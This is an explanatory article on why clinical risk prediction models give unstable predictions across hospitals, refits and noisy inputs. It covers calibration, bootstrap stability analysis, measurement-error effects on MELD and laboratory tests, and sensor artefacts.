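# Data drift, noisy inputs and unstable clinical AI predictions, and how multi-centre evaluations test for them

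## Clinical risk predictions and what it means for them to be unstable

A clinical prediction model is a formula or a trained computer program that turns a patient's data into an estimated probability of a disease or an event. General practitioners in the United Kingdom use one, QRISK3, to estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, and hospital staff in many countries add up points for abnormal vital signs to find patients who are getting worse. More recent models use machine learning, in which a program fits flexible rules to large numbers of past records, and they may also use blood tests, scans and written notes. The estimates can go wrong even when the patient hasn't changed, because sensors misread, test results arrive late, hospitals measure and treat people differently, and clinical practice changes over the years. Researchers look for these failures through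 multi-centre evaluation, which means testing a finished model at several hospitals and comparing the results.

### How a ward model produces a risk

Take a model that estimates the chance that a ward patient will deteriorate, meaning die or move to intensive care, within the next 24 hours. Its inputs are heart rate, oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, which a clip on the finger usually measures), blood tests such as lactate, and the time of each measurement. Developers start from past admissions whose outcome they know. A fitting procedure searches for the weights or rules under which the computed probabilities best match what happened to those patients, and the developers then freeze the result. In logistic regression, a long-established method, the model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability p:

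log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × heart rate + b₂ × oxygen saturation + b₃ × lactate + …

The left-hand side is the log-odds of deterioration. On this scale, a probability of 50% is 0, 10% is about −2.2 and 90% is about +2.2. A tree-based model instead uses cut-points, such as "saturation below 92%", and combines the results of many decision trees.

A single reading does not show whether a measurement is rising or falling. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) points out that a heart rate that has climbed from 70 to 100 in four hours may be more significant than a steady 100. Traditional points-based scores cannot distinguish between the two.

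Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe one such model in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. They built it from 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals in Illinois. It has 97 inputs, including trends and the time of day, and computes a new score from 0 to 100 whenever a new observation enters the record. The score depends on how the software handles missing and implausible values as well as on the patient's condition. When there is no new value, the software carries the last one forward, but only for 24 hours for lactate and blood gases, because those values change quickly and doctors tend to order the tests for patients who are already deteriorating. It discards physiologically implausible entries and treats them as missing.

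### How researchers measure the quality of predictions

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose two patients deteriorate, with predicted risks of 30% and 8%, and three stay well, with predicted risks of 12%, 5% and 2%. Pairing each patient who deteriorated with each who stayed well gives six pairs. The model orders five of them correctly but ranks the 8% patient, who deteriorated, below the 12% patient, who stayed well, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

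Only the order counts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, note that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave the AUROC exactly where it was, even though no patient would then look ill enough to treat. Hence the need for calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Two numbers summarise it, and both come from fitting a line on the log-odds scale:

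log-odds of the observed outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

Analysts estimate the calibration intercept, a, while holding b at 1. A negative intercept means the predictions are too high on average, and a positive one means they are too low. At −0.5, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of about 6%. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, in 894 women from a later study. Its AUROC was 0.91, but the women had 23% more malignant tumours than the model predicted, and the intercept was 0.81. Taken at face value, that intercept means a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of roughly 20%.

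The calibration slope is the value of b when analysts estimate it rather than fix it at 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. *COMBIO* (2026), which derives risk scores from routine laboratory panels, reports a slope of 1.05 for its mortality model on test patients from the source database and 0.69 on patients from an independent one. With a slope of 0.69, if a prediction of 50% is correct, a predicted 90% corresponds to an actual risk of about 82% and a predicted 10% to about 18%.

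Doctors usually act on a predicted risk only when it crosses an alert threshold. For example, a model with a threshold of 10% might flag 200 of 1,000 ward patients, including 30 of the 50 who deteriorate. Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the model flags, here 30/50 or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, here 30/200 or 15%. Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the outcome is. On a ward where only 25 in 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among patients who do not deteriorate would give a positive predictive value of about 8%.

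Choosing the threshold is a medical judgement. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true one. For eCARTv5, Churpek and colleagues report a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0% at a score of 93. Raising the threshold to 97 increased the positive predictive value to 14.2% but reduced the sensitivity to 38.6%.

### Three phenomena under one name

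A model is unstable, in the broad sense, when its predictions or accuracy change without a corresponding change in the patient's true condition or risk. Researchers use the word "instability" for at least three different problems, and a model can have one without the others.

Between-dataset instability occurs when a fixed model is more accurate on one set of patients than on another. Churpek and colleagues tested eCARTv5 on past records from three health systems, and its AUROC ranged from 0.807 to 0.872 across them. Scores that don't use machine learning can vary in the same way. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compares six ward scores at seven hospital campuses. One of them, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), is a fixed table of points for vital signs, and its AUROC ranged from 0.784 to 0.870. All six scores did best at the same campus, which suggests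 that something about the patients or records there made it easier to rank patients by risk, whichever score was used.

Input instability occurs when a model's prediction for the same patient changes because an input changed in a way that has no clinical meaning. For example, if a tree-based ward model has a cut-point at an oxygen saturation of 92%, a reading of 91% instead of 92% can make the predicted risk jump noticeably. To test for this, researchers need two inputs that should give the same prediction. *Foundation model for cancer imaging biomarkers* used pairs of chest scans from 26 patients, taken within 15 minutes of each other, too short a time for a tumour to change. It also randomly moved the point marking each tumour's position 50 times and compared the resulting predictions.

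When given exactly the same input again, most conventional models return the same number, but large language models may not, because they usually generate answers with some randomness. In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, researchers asked each model five times what share of a given photograph was burned skin. The typical gap between the largest and smallest answer was 25 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 for Fable 5. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* adopts the US Food and Drug Administration's distinction between repeatability, which is the agreement of repeated measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility, which is their agreement under different conditions specified in advance.

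Refit instability occurs when two models built by the same procedure are equally accurate on average but give the same patient different risks. It is the least visible of the three because a hospital that has only one of the models cannot detect the instability from that model's output.

### Refit instability in numbers

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, point out that any published model is one of many that might have existed, because a different sample of the same size from the same population would have produced different weights. They simulated a population in which they knew everyone's true risk, drew 1,000 separate samples of 100 people, and fitted a logistic regression to each, with a penalty (the LASSO) that shrinks weights and drops weak inputs. They compared the models' predictions at four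 levels: the average risk, the whole distribution of risks, the risks of subgroups and the risks of individuals. The variation in the average was tolerable, as 95% of the models gave an average between 0.42 and 0.58 when the truth was 0.5. But one person with a true risk of about 0.5 received predictions from 0.14 to 0.85.

Larger samples made predictions more stable, though more slowly for individuals than for averages. The authors' formula for a minimum sample gave 385 people here. At that size, the calibration curves had begun to settle, but individual risks still varied greatly. With 5,000 people, someone with a true risk of 0.5 could still get a prediction about 0.1 too high or too low.

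Real developers have one data set and do not know anybody's true risk. Riley and Collins therefore recommend the bootstrap, a way of imitating new samples with the old one:

1. Record the original model's prediction for each of the N patients in the development data.
2. Draw N patients from those data with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Repeat the entire model-building procedure on the new sample, including any selection of inputs and tuning.
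4. Apply the resulting model to the original N patients, and go back to the second step until there are at least 200 such models.

A prediction instability plot then shows each patient's original risk on the horizontal axis and all their bootstrap risks on the vertical axis. A narrow band along the diagonal indicates stable predictions. The average absolute difference between a patient's bootstrap predictions and the original one summarises the instability as a single number. The classification instability index is the proportion of bootstrap models that put the patient on the other side of the alert threshold from the original model.

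They tested this on GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack patients of whom about 7% died within 30 days. A logistic regression on all 40,830 patients was very stable, with an average distance of 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point. On a random 300 patients, the distance was 0.03, and a patient with an original risk of 0.5 had bootstrap risks from 0.1 to 0.8. Stability also depended on how the model was built. With 752 patients, a random forest (an average over many decision trees) had a distance of 0.047 under the software's default settings and 0.019 with limited tree depth. A LASSO model on the same 752 patients also had a distance of 0.019. Its bootstrap AUROCs ranged only from about 0.74 to 0.79, but a patient with an original risk of 0.4 could have a bootstrap risk anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

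Riley and Collins acknowledge that the bootstrap can only simulate further samples from the population that supplied the data. It therefore can't reveal problems that would arise at a different hospital.

Later work has added sources of variation that resampling leaves out. Neural networks start from random weights and process their training data in random order, so the same data can yield different networks. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, retrained each of their models 100 times and measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of each patient's predicted risks. In simulated data with 500 training patients, for people whose true risk lay between 0.4 and 0.5, retraining on fresh samples gave widths of 0.39 and 0.49 for two neural networks and 0.26 for a logistic regression. Changing only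 the random seed gave widths of 0.11 and 0.14 for the networks and zero for a logistic regression with a deterministic fitting routine. Miller and Blume call the effect of the seed comparable to that of resampling. In these figures it is a little over a quarter as large, but it can still move a patient across a threshold.

Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 ovarian cancer models at each of several sample sizes and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. When only the training sample changed, the average width of the 95% range of a patient's predicted risks fell from 0.22 with 400 training patients to 0.04 with 10,000. When the modelling method, the definitions of the inputs and the hospital that supplied the data changed too, the width was still 0.39 with 10,000, although the average AUROC was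 between 0.92 and 0.93. The training data were synthetic copies of real records, and much of the 0.39 is not refit instability in the strict sense, because the procedure for building the models also changed. Still, the comparison shows that collecting more patients reduces only part of the instability. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, found similar disagreement on a smaller scale among three models for blood clots in the leg, all with an AUROC of 0.84. One patient's risk was 2.8% under one model, above the decision threshold of 2%, and about 1.1% and 1.2% under the other two.

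*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Matijevic and Yau, 2026) tries to reduce instability during training by penalising a neural network when its predictions differ from those of networks trained on bootstrap samples of the same data. In GUSTO-I, the average distance from the bootstrap networks' median prediction dropped from 0.059 to 0.019, with the AUROC about unchanged. The result is promising but somewhat circular, because this distance is very close to the quantity that the penalty minimises. A more direct test would retrain the penalised network on fresh samples and check whether its predictions remain stable.

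The uncertainty around a predicted risk matters most when its range crosses the threshold for a clinical decision. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider at a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 10%. A range from 30% to 95% is very wide but doesn't change the decision, because all of it is above the threshold, whereas a range from 5% to 30% leaves the decision open. In *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period*, the developers of a childhood mental health model were reassured for the same reason. A child with a predicted risk of 0.2 had a bootstrap range of 0.10 to 0.30, all of it above their threshold of 0.08.

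Researchers disagree about what to do with the uncertainty that remains. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, want models to report it. They describe a heart attack model built on 500 patients that gives one person a risk of 0.24, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.58. A doctor who sees only the 0.24 cannot know how weak the evidence is. Others argue that a probability already expresses uncertainty and that adding an interval may confuse or frighten patients. Riley and colleagues partly agree and do not recommend showing the interval to every patient. Barreñada and colleagues add that a model can improve decisions across a population even when its individual estimates are unstable, and that this is sufficient reason to use it. That seems a good reason to use a model rather than none, but a weaker reason to choose the less stable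 of two equally accurate models.

### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose a patient's heart rate rises from 70 at noon to 100 at four, the patient really is sicker, and the predicted risk triples. The prediction is not unstable, because it should change when the patient's condition does. But a true change and a bad reading can look identical in the record. The scans taken 15 minutes apart are a useful test because the patient is unlikely to have changed much between them.

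A predicted risk is the risk among people with the same known characteristics, so it should change when new information arrives. For example, when a lactate result arrives at one o'clock from blood drawn at noon, the predicted risk can jump even though the patient is the same as a minute earlier. If this counted as instability, every useful test would make a model unstable. In a model with eCARTv5's rules, that lactate value is treated as missing once it passes the 24-hour limit, and the score may change although nobody has learned anything new about the patient. This second kind of change is instability, at least when the change is large.

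A model's predictions can be stable but clinically useless. A model that returns the average risk, say 5%, for everyone is unaffected by faulty sensors and barely changes when refitted on a large new sample. However, its AUROC is 0.5 in every hospital, and with an alert threshold of 10% it never flags anyone, so its sensitivity is zero. It is calibrated only where 5% of patients deteriorate; at a hospital where 8% do, the calibration intercept would be about 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues treat such a model as the zero point on one of their scales of overall performance. The example is relevant to real models because penalties like the LASSO gain stability by pulling predictions part of the way towards the average. Some of that pull removes noise, but too much removes the differences between patients that the model is meant to detect. Language models raise a similar problem. In *Large language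 models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases*, the models that gave the most consistent answers were not necessarily the ones that agreed with the expert consensus.

### Noise, artefact, drift and site shift

The ward model's predictions can be unstable for four reasons that are easy to confuse: noise, artefacts, data drift and site shift. Noise is random error that varies from one reading to the next, as when the monitor shows a heart rate of 88, then 91, then 87, while the heart beats steadily. An artefact is a false feature produced by equipment, a procedure or movement, as when the finger clip slips and the saturation reads 78% in a patient who is breathing comfortably. Both affect one patient's inputs, so they cause input instability. Data drift is a change in one hospital's data since the model was built, for instance after the laboratory replaces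 its lactate analyser. Site shift is a difference in data between hospitals. Churpek and colleagues found this when one of their three health systems had more missing trends in respiratory rate than the others, probably because staff there charted it less often. Drift and site shift affect the inputs or outcomes of whole groups of patients and appear as between-dataset instability. Barreñada and colleagues also call differences between hospitals "data drift", but the two need different tests. Testing for drift requires following one hospital over time, while testing for site shift requires at least two hospitals.

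## How measurement error changes a predicted risk

A hospital that buys a new glucose meter, or asks patients for their weight instead of putting them on a scale, changes the inputs to its prediction models without changing its patients. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings on the performance of prediction*, worked out what such a change does to a model's AUROC and calibration. They started from the standard equation for measurement error:

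W = ψ + θX + ε

Here X is the more exact measurement, such as weight on a scale, and W is the value in the record, such as the weight a patient reports. The offset ψ (psi) shifts every value by the same amount. The scaling θ (theta) stretches or shrinks the values, and ε (epsilon) is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². If ψ is 0, θ is 1 and there is no noise, W and X are identical.

Luijken and colleagues define X as the better of two measurements in actual use, rather than the error-free value statisticians usually mean, because clinics hardly ever have that value. They study measurement heterogeneity, which arises when staff measure an input differently where a model is developed and where it is used. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists everyday causes, including assay kits and scanners from different manufacturers, different methods of taking blood pressure,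 and findings that depend on the clinician's experience. The idea is fairly recent. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction* (2024) credits the first paper to treat measurement error as a problem of moving a model between settings to Pajouheshnia and colleagues, who used a case study in deep vein thrombosis.

### Random, systematic and differential error

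Random error adds only noise to the true value. For example, repeated weighings on one scale scatter around the patient's true weight. Two hospitals differ in random error if one has more precise scales than the other.

Systematic error comes from the offset or the scaling. A replacement glucose meter from another manufacturer may read slightly higher throughout, which is an offset. When people report their own weight, heavier people tend to understate it by more, which is a scaling error with θ below 1.

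Measurement error is differential when it depends on the outcome. If doctors take a history after the diagnosis, patients who have the disease may recall more of their past than healthy people do. A model can also cause differential error. Once doctors know that it uses body weight, they may weigh the patients they are worried about and only ask the others what they weigh. The recorded weights are then more precise for the patients who are more likely to have the outcome.

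### One blood test at two hospitals

Suppose a model uses a single blood test, X, and half of the patients have the outcome. Among patients without the outcome, X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Among patients with the outcome, the mean is 1 and the variance is the same. Comparing the heights of the two bell curves at a value x gives the correct log-odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5

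The correct weight is therefore 1, and a logistic regression on a large sample would estimate it closely. The AUROC is the probability that a random patient with the outcome has a higher value than a random patient without it. The difference between their values has mean 1 and variance 2, so the AUROC is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

A second hospital uses the frozen model with a less precise analyser, which adds noise with a variance of 0.25. The group means stay 1 apart, but the variance in each group grows to 1.25, and the AUROC falls to Φ(1/√2.5), about 0.74. The correct log-odds at this hospital are 0.8 × (w − 0.5), because the larger variance divides the weight by 1.25. The model still computes w − 0.5, so the calibration slope is 0.8. Very high readings now partly reflect upward errors, but the model calculates risk as if they reflected only sickness.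 About 85% of patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the outcome, as do about 15% of those with a predicted risk of 10%.

The same noise causes input instability. Its standard deviation is 0.5, so about two readings in three fall within 0.5 of the exact value. For a patient whose exact value gives a risk of 10%, those readings give predicted risks from about 6% to 15.5%.

Suppose the second hospital's analyser is precise but reads 0.5 too high. Every patient's predicted log-odds rise by 0.5. The patients' ranking and the AUROC do not change. But for a patient whose risk is 10%, the log-odds rise from −2.2 to −1.7, so the model predicts 15.5%. The calibration slope is still 1, and the intercept is −0.5.

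Scaling and noise can partly hide each other. For a model built on exact values in this example, the calibration slope at the second hospital is

slope = θ / (θ² + σ²)

If θ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.25, the slope is exactly 1, but the AUROC has dropped to 0.69 and the predictions are too low on average, with an intercept of 0.25.

Differential error can even make a model look better. If the second hospital's readings are 0.25 too high, but only in patients who have the outcome, the AUROC rises to 0.81 even though the blood test is no better. It rises because the readings now contain some information about the outcome that would not be there if staff measured everyone in the same way.

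### Why cleaner data can also harm calibration

If the developers had also used the noisy analyser, their regression would have found a weight of 0.8. At any hospital with the same amount of noise, the model would then have an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration slope of 1. The noise makes the model less accurate, but the predicted risks remain calibrated because the weight already accounts for the noise.

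If a hospital with exact measurements uses that model, the AUROC rises to 0.76, but the model still uses a weight of 0.8 when the correct weight there is 1. The calibration slope is 1/0.8, or 1.25, so the predictions are not extreme enough. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, about 94% have the outcome.

| Readings used to build the model | Readings where doctors use it | AUROC in use | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
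|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact | Noisy (σ² = 0.25) | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Noisy (σ² = 0.25) | Noisy (σ² = 0.25) | 0.74 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy (σ² = 0.25) | Exact | 0.76 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Exact | 0.5 too high | 0.76 | 1 | −0.5 |

The zero intercepts in the rows with unequal noise assume that half of the patients have the outcome. If only 10% have it, a model built on exact readings predicts an average risk of about 10.7% at the noisy hospital, because at low risks an upward error raises the probability more than an equal downward error lowers it.

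This explains a disagreement in the earlier literature. Many researchers had assumed that measurement error does not threaten the validity of a prediction model, and Khudyakov and colleagues had proved that it does not affect calibration. Luijken and colleagues point out that this proof covers a model tested on the same data used to develop it, so the error is necessarily the same in development and testing.

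They advise developers to use data measured the way the clinic measures, even if better data are available. A model developed on a clinical trial's careful, standardised measurements may be overconfident on the ward. An existing model tested on trial data may show a higher AUROC than it would in the clinic, while its predictions are too close to the average.

### The size of the effect in simulations and in patients

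In their 2019 simulations, Luijken and colleagues tested 432 combinations of measurement error at development and at validation. For each combination, they built a logistic regression on 2,000 simulated patients and tested it on 2,000 others. They repeated this 10,000 times. The input had a standard deviation of 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2.

When a model had a single input and the data were noisier at validation than at development, the average AUROC fell from 0.75 to between 0.59 and 0.73, depending on the scaling and offset, and the calibration slope was between 0.25 and 0.43. With cleaner data at validation, the AUROC rose from 0.66 to between 0.68 and 0.78, but the slope was between 2.16 and 3.16. When the error was the same at development and validation, the AUROC was 0.70 at both and the slope was 1.00. In four scenarios with differential noise, the slope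 ranged from 0.55 to 1.86.

An offset of 0.25 in the input gave a calibration intercept of about −0.22 when the model was developed on the more precise data, and about −0.08 when developed on the noisier data. Noise in the development data shrinks the input's weight. The model multiplies the offset by that weight, so the same offset shifts the prediction less.

These ranges show the direction of the effects better than their usual size. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 contributes four times as much variance as the real differences between patients, and few laboratory tests are that noisy. The effects were also smaller in models with two inputs, particularly when only one of them changed. A model with dozens of inputs, such as eCARTv5, should be even less sensitive to an error in any one input, unless the same fault affects several at once.

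Luijken, Wynants and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effects in real patients in *Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models in clinical examples*. They used three data sets in which the same patients had an input measured in two ways, built a logistic regression with one measurement and tested it with the other. Because the patients were the same, only the measurement could explain a change in performance. Across nine pairs of measurements, each tested in both directions, the calibration slope ranged from 0.50 to 1.67 and the intercept from −0.70 to 1.43. The AUROC changed by at most 0.08.

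The extremes came from a data set of only 75 women in early pregnancy, where the model used the hormone hCG to predict whether the pregnancy was developing in the womb. Developing the model on blood samples and applying it to urine samples gave the slope of 0.50 (95% interval 0.22 to 0.91). Developing it on urine and applying it to blood gave the slope of 1.67 (0.83 to 3.47). Switching between two blood assay kits made little visible difference, with slopes of 1.01 and 0.86, but these intervals were also very wide.

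In the two large data sets, of 5,914 women with ovarian masses and 19,866 patients with bowel cancer, the calibration slopes ranged only from 0.71 to 1.08. Replacing a tumour's largest diameter with its mean diameter made little difference. How affected relatives were counted made more difference to a model of inherited bowel cancer risk. When the test data left out second-degree relatives, its predictions were too low, with a calibration intercept of 0.41. Effects were larger for inputs strongly linked to the outcome and for pairs of measurements that agreed poorly. The typical danger is therefore moderate miscalibration, which barely changes the AUROC.

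### Estimating the damage before a model goes into use

A model can pass an external validation and still fail in the clinic if the development and validation data were measured carefully and the clinic's data are not. Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, simulated this situation for models that predict whether an event happens by a certain time. Each simulated data set had a million people. Development and validation used the exact input, and the final stage, which represented the clinic, used the error-prone measurement W with various offsets, scalings and amounts of noise.

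With unchanged measurements, the AUROC was 0.74 and the ratio of observed to expected events was 1.00. With changed measurements, the AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 and the ratio from 0.89 to 1.19. A ratio below 1 means that the predicted risks were too high on average. Random noise caused most of the drop in AUROC and pushed the ratio slightly below 1, while offsets mainly affected the ratio. In the worst cases, an index of overall accuracy fell from 0.17 to −0.17. Giving everybody the average risk would score 0 on this index, so a model that had validated well became less accurate than that.

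They then proposed a seven-step analysis to estimate the effect of measurement error in advance. Their example is a Chinese model that predicts the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes from age, body mass index (BMI), triglycerides and fasting glucose. Their validation data covered 15,464 people from a Japanese health-check programme, and they imagined a clinic that would ask patients for their height and weight.

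1. State what the model should predict, in whom and from which measurements. Here it is the six-year diabetes risk of Asian adults at a preventive check-up, with BMI from self-reported height and weight.
2. Report whether staff measured the inputs in the validation data as the clinic will. They roughly did for age, triglycerides and glucose, but not for BMI.
3. Choose one input that the clinic will measure differently, in this case BMI.
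4. Write down how the two measurements relate: BMI in the clinic = ψ + θ × BMI in the validation data + ε.
5. Search the literature for plausible values. Studies comparing reported with measured BMI suggested an offset between −1 and 0, a scaling between 0.9 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of up to 1.5.
6. Alter the BMI values in the validation data accordingly, run the model again and recalculate its performance.
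7. Report the results alongside the ordinary validation.

The AUROC and overall accuracy barely changed in the simulated clinic, but calibration got worse as the difference in BMI measurement grew. In extreme cases, the predicted risks were about 1.5 times too high. This direction is puzzling because, at the extreme of these ranges, a measured BMI of 25 becomes 21.5 on average, which should lower the predictions if a higher BMI raises the risk. Luijken and colleagues note that the size of the effect depends on whether the software first subtracts the average from the model's score. Many statistical packages do this by default, but clinics probably do not.

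The researchers concluded that the clinic need not collect new data to update the model. The average predicted risk was about 1%, and an error of that size would be unlikely to change anyone's treatment. Moving the model to Japan had reduced its accuracy more than the change in BMI had. Before they recalibrated it to the Japanese data, the model had predicted about twice as many cases of diabetes as occurred.

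The analysis covers only one input at a time, although fasting glucose may also vary with how well patients follow the instruction to fast. It also assumes that the clinic's measurements are noisier than the research data. The literature may contain no values for the fifth step. In that case, Luijken and colleagues suggest measuring a sample of patients with both the clinic's method and the research method, which is probably less work than a full validation study in the clinic.

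### The same blood in different laboratories

Laboratory tests allow a direct check, because several laboratories can analyse the same sample. The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) is a useful case. It predicts death within three months, and many countries use it to decide who gets a donated liver first. Its original formula is

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

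where INR (international normalised ratio) measures how slowly the blood clots, and bilirubin and creatinine are in milligrams per decilitre.

In *Interlaboratory variability in assessment of the model of end-stage liver disease score* (2008), Lisman, Van Leeuwen and colleagues sent samples from 15 patients on a transplant waiting list to seven European laboratories. The highest and lowest scores for the same blood differed by 4.8 points on average. Differences in bilirubin accounted for 1 point, those in creatinine for up to 3, and those in INR for 2 to 12, depending on the patient. This is partly because the formula gives INR about three times the weight of bilirubin.

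INR results also varied much less in patients taking anticoagulant tablets than in patients with liver disease. Laboratories calibrate the INR for people on those tablets, and the calibration evidently does not carry over to people whose clotting is slow for another reason. So the error can depend on the disease as well as the laboratory.

The error in a creatinine result depends heavily on the chemistry of the test. *Impact of Different Creatinine Measurement Methods on Liver Transplant Allocation* describes two established methods. The Jaffé method measures the colour that creatinine produces with picric acid, and the other method uses enzymes. Different substances in the blood can interfere with each. *Creatinine assay interferences compromises MELD accuracy and may bias liver allocation* found that, of several versions of MELD, reMELD-Na changed the most when creatinine was corrected.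 MELD 3.0 may have been less sensitive because it also uses sex and albumin and sets different limits on creatinine. The same assay error can therefore affect one model much more than another that predicts the same thing.

These changes may not be visible in a hospital's data. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, warn that a model may lose accuracy on another platform even if the test has the same name and unit. They distinguish between standardisation and harmonisation. Tests are standardised when laboratories can trace their results to a common reference method or material. Tests are harmonised when no complete reference system exists and laboratories can only bring their results into closer agreement. For harmonised tests, Li and Plebani want developers to document how comparable the results are and to check the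 model on each method that hospitals will use.

Standardisation does not remove every error, and laboratories work to limits of acceptable bias. Yesil, Talli and colleagues, in *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*, tested whether biases within those limits could harm a model. Their model was a support vector machine, which separates two groups of patients with a boundary, based on blood counts and the erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a marker of inflammation. They applied 26 combinations of bias, with biases of up to 7.7% for white cells and 31.6% for the sedimentation rate. The AUROC was 0.906 on the original data and 0.878 in the worst combination, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

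That is mildly reassuring, but the data came from only 211 people, and the interval around the worst result ran from 0.759 to 0.966. The model also had the fairly easy task of separating outpatients from patients on wards for acute inflammation. As the blood-test example showed, a consistent bias can shift every predicted risk and leave the AUROC unchanged.

### Where the linear account fails

The formulas above assume that the recorded value varies linearly with the exact value and that the log-odds vary linearly with the recorded value. Many real models and measurements break at least one of these assumptions.

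In the blood-test example, a decision tree with a single cut-point at 0.5 gives patients above the cut-point a risk of 69% and everyone else a risk of 31%, with an AUROC of 0.69. If the analyser reads 0.5 too high, 83% of patients keep the same prediction, while the other 17% jump from 31% to 69%, and the AUROC falls to 0.67. In the logistic model, the same offset changed every patient's predicted risk somewhat but did not change the AUROC. Averaging over many trees makes the jumps smaller, but the effect of an error still depends on how many patients lie near the cut-points.

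MELD is linear in the logarithms of its inputs, so a constant offset changes the score more when the true value is low. An INR measured 0.3 too high adds about two points for a patient whose true INR is 1.5, but only about one for a patient whose true INR is 3.

A rule built into a model can turn a small recording error into a large error in the predicted risk. For patients who have had enough dialysis in the past week, MELD replaces the measured creatinine with 4.0 mg/dl. Hunold, Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver*, reviewed 7,270 MELD requests at Leipzig University Hospital and found 30 that wrongly recorded enough dialysis to trigger this rule. Correcting these entries lowered the patients' median score from 33.0 to 22.5. Errors this rare would hardly affect the score's average accuracy, but each could have moved a patient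 far up the waiting list.

Omitting a data-processing rule can similarly distort predictions. One of the ovarian cancer models in the 2020 study by Luijken and colleagues treats any solid tumour component wider than 50 mm as exactly 50 mm. When they left out this cap, as a hospital might by mistake, the calibration slope fell to 0.71 and the intercept to −0.44. The resulting error was zero up to 50 mm and grew with width above that, so a single offset and scaling factor cannot describe it.

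Yes/no inputs don't fit the equation well either, because a "no" can only be wrong in one direction. Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025), in *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, took the records of 6,794 people aged 55 or over, half of them with dementia, and altered between 5% and 30% of the diagnosis codes. AUROC fell as noise increased for logistic regression, a support vector machine and a tree-based model. With 5% random noise, the largest weight in the logistic regression fell from 0.98 to 0.37, and another fell from 0.83 to 0.05. Rare diagnoses are especially vulnerable. If 2% of people have a condition and 5% of all entries flip, only about 28% of the recorded cases are real. The models were trained on the noisy data, so the experiment shows the accuracy lost to noise during development, not the effect of moving a model to a noisier hospital.

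If the recorded values and the outcome are related in the same way at both hospitals, a model that is calibrated at the first is also calibrated at the second. This does not require linearity, so it applies to a random forest or a neural network as well as a regression. In non-linear cases, however, a formula can't predict how much harm a given difference between the hospitals will do.

Li and Plebani suggest simulating measurement error instead, using the Monte Carlo method. Researchers draw many plausible errors at random, add them to a patient's results and run the model on each altered version. The spread of the outputs shows how much measurement error could change that patient's prediction. In *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) propose a similar test for whole models, which they call analytical stress testing. A laboratory would introduce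 realistic bias, imprecision, missing values or a change of method into its data and measure the model's performance again. The sixth step of the 2022 analysis already works this way and would suit any type of model. The fourth step is harder to adapt because researchers have to describe the errors realistically, including errors that grow with the value, affect only some patients or occur in several tests at once.

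## Sensor artefacts, poor images and errors in clinical text

A laboratory result reaches a model as one number, which may be too high or too low. A pulse signal, a photograph or a note can go wrong in more ways, because the software first has to find the useful features in it. For example, if a smartwatch slips, the software may count heartbeats that never happened. The equation for measurement error describes such artefacts poorly, because they come in bursts and affect some patients far more than others.

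### How a false heartbeat reaches a model

Smartwatches and the finger clips of pulse oximeters use an optical measurement called photoplethysmography (PPG). The device shines light into the skin and measures how much passes through or comes back. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the tissue, which then absorbs more light, so the signal rises and falls with the pulse. A loose or shifting sensor also alters the signal because it changes the path of the light.

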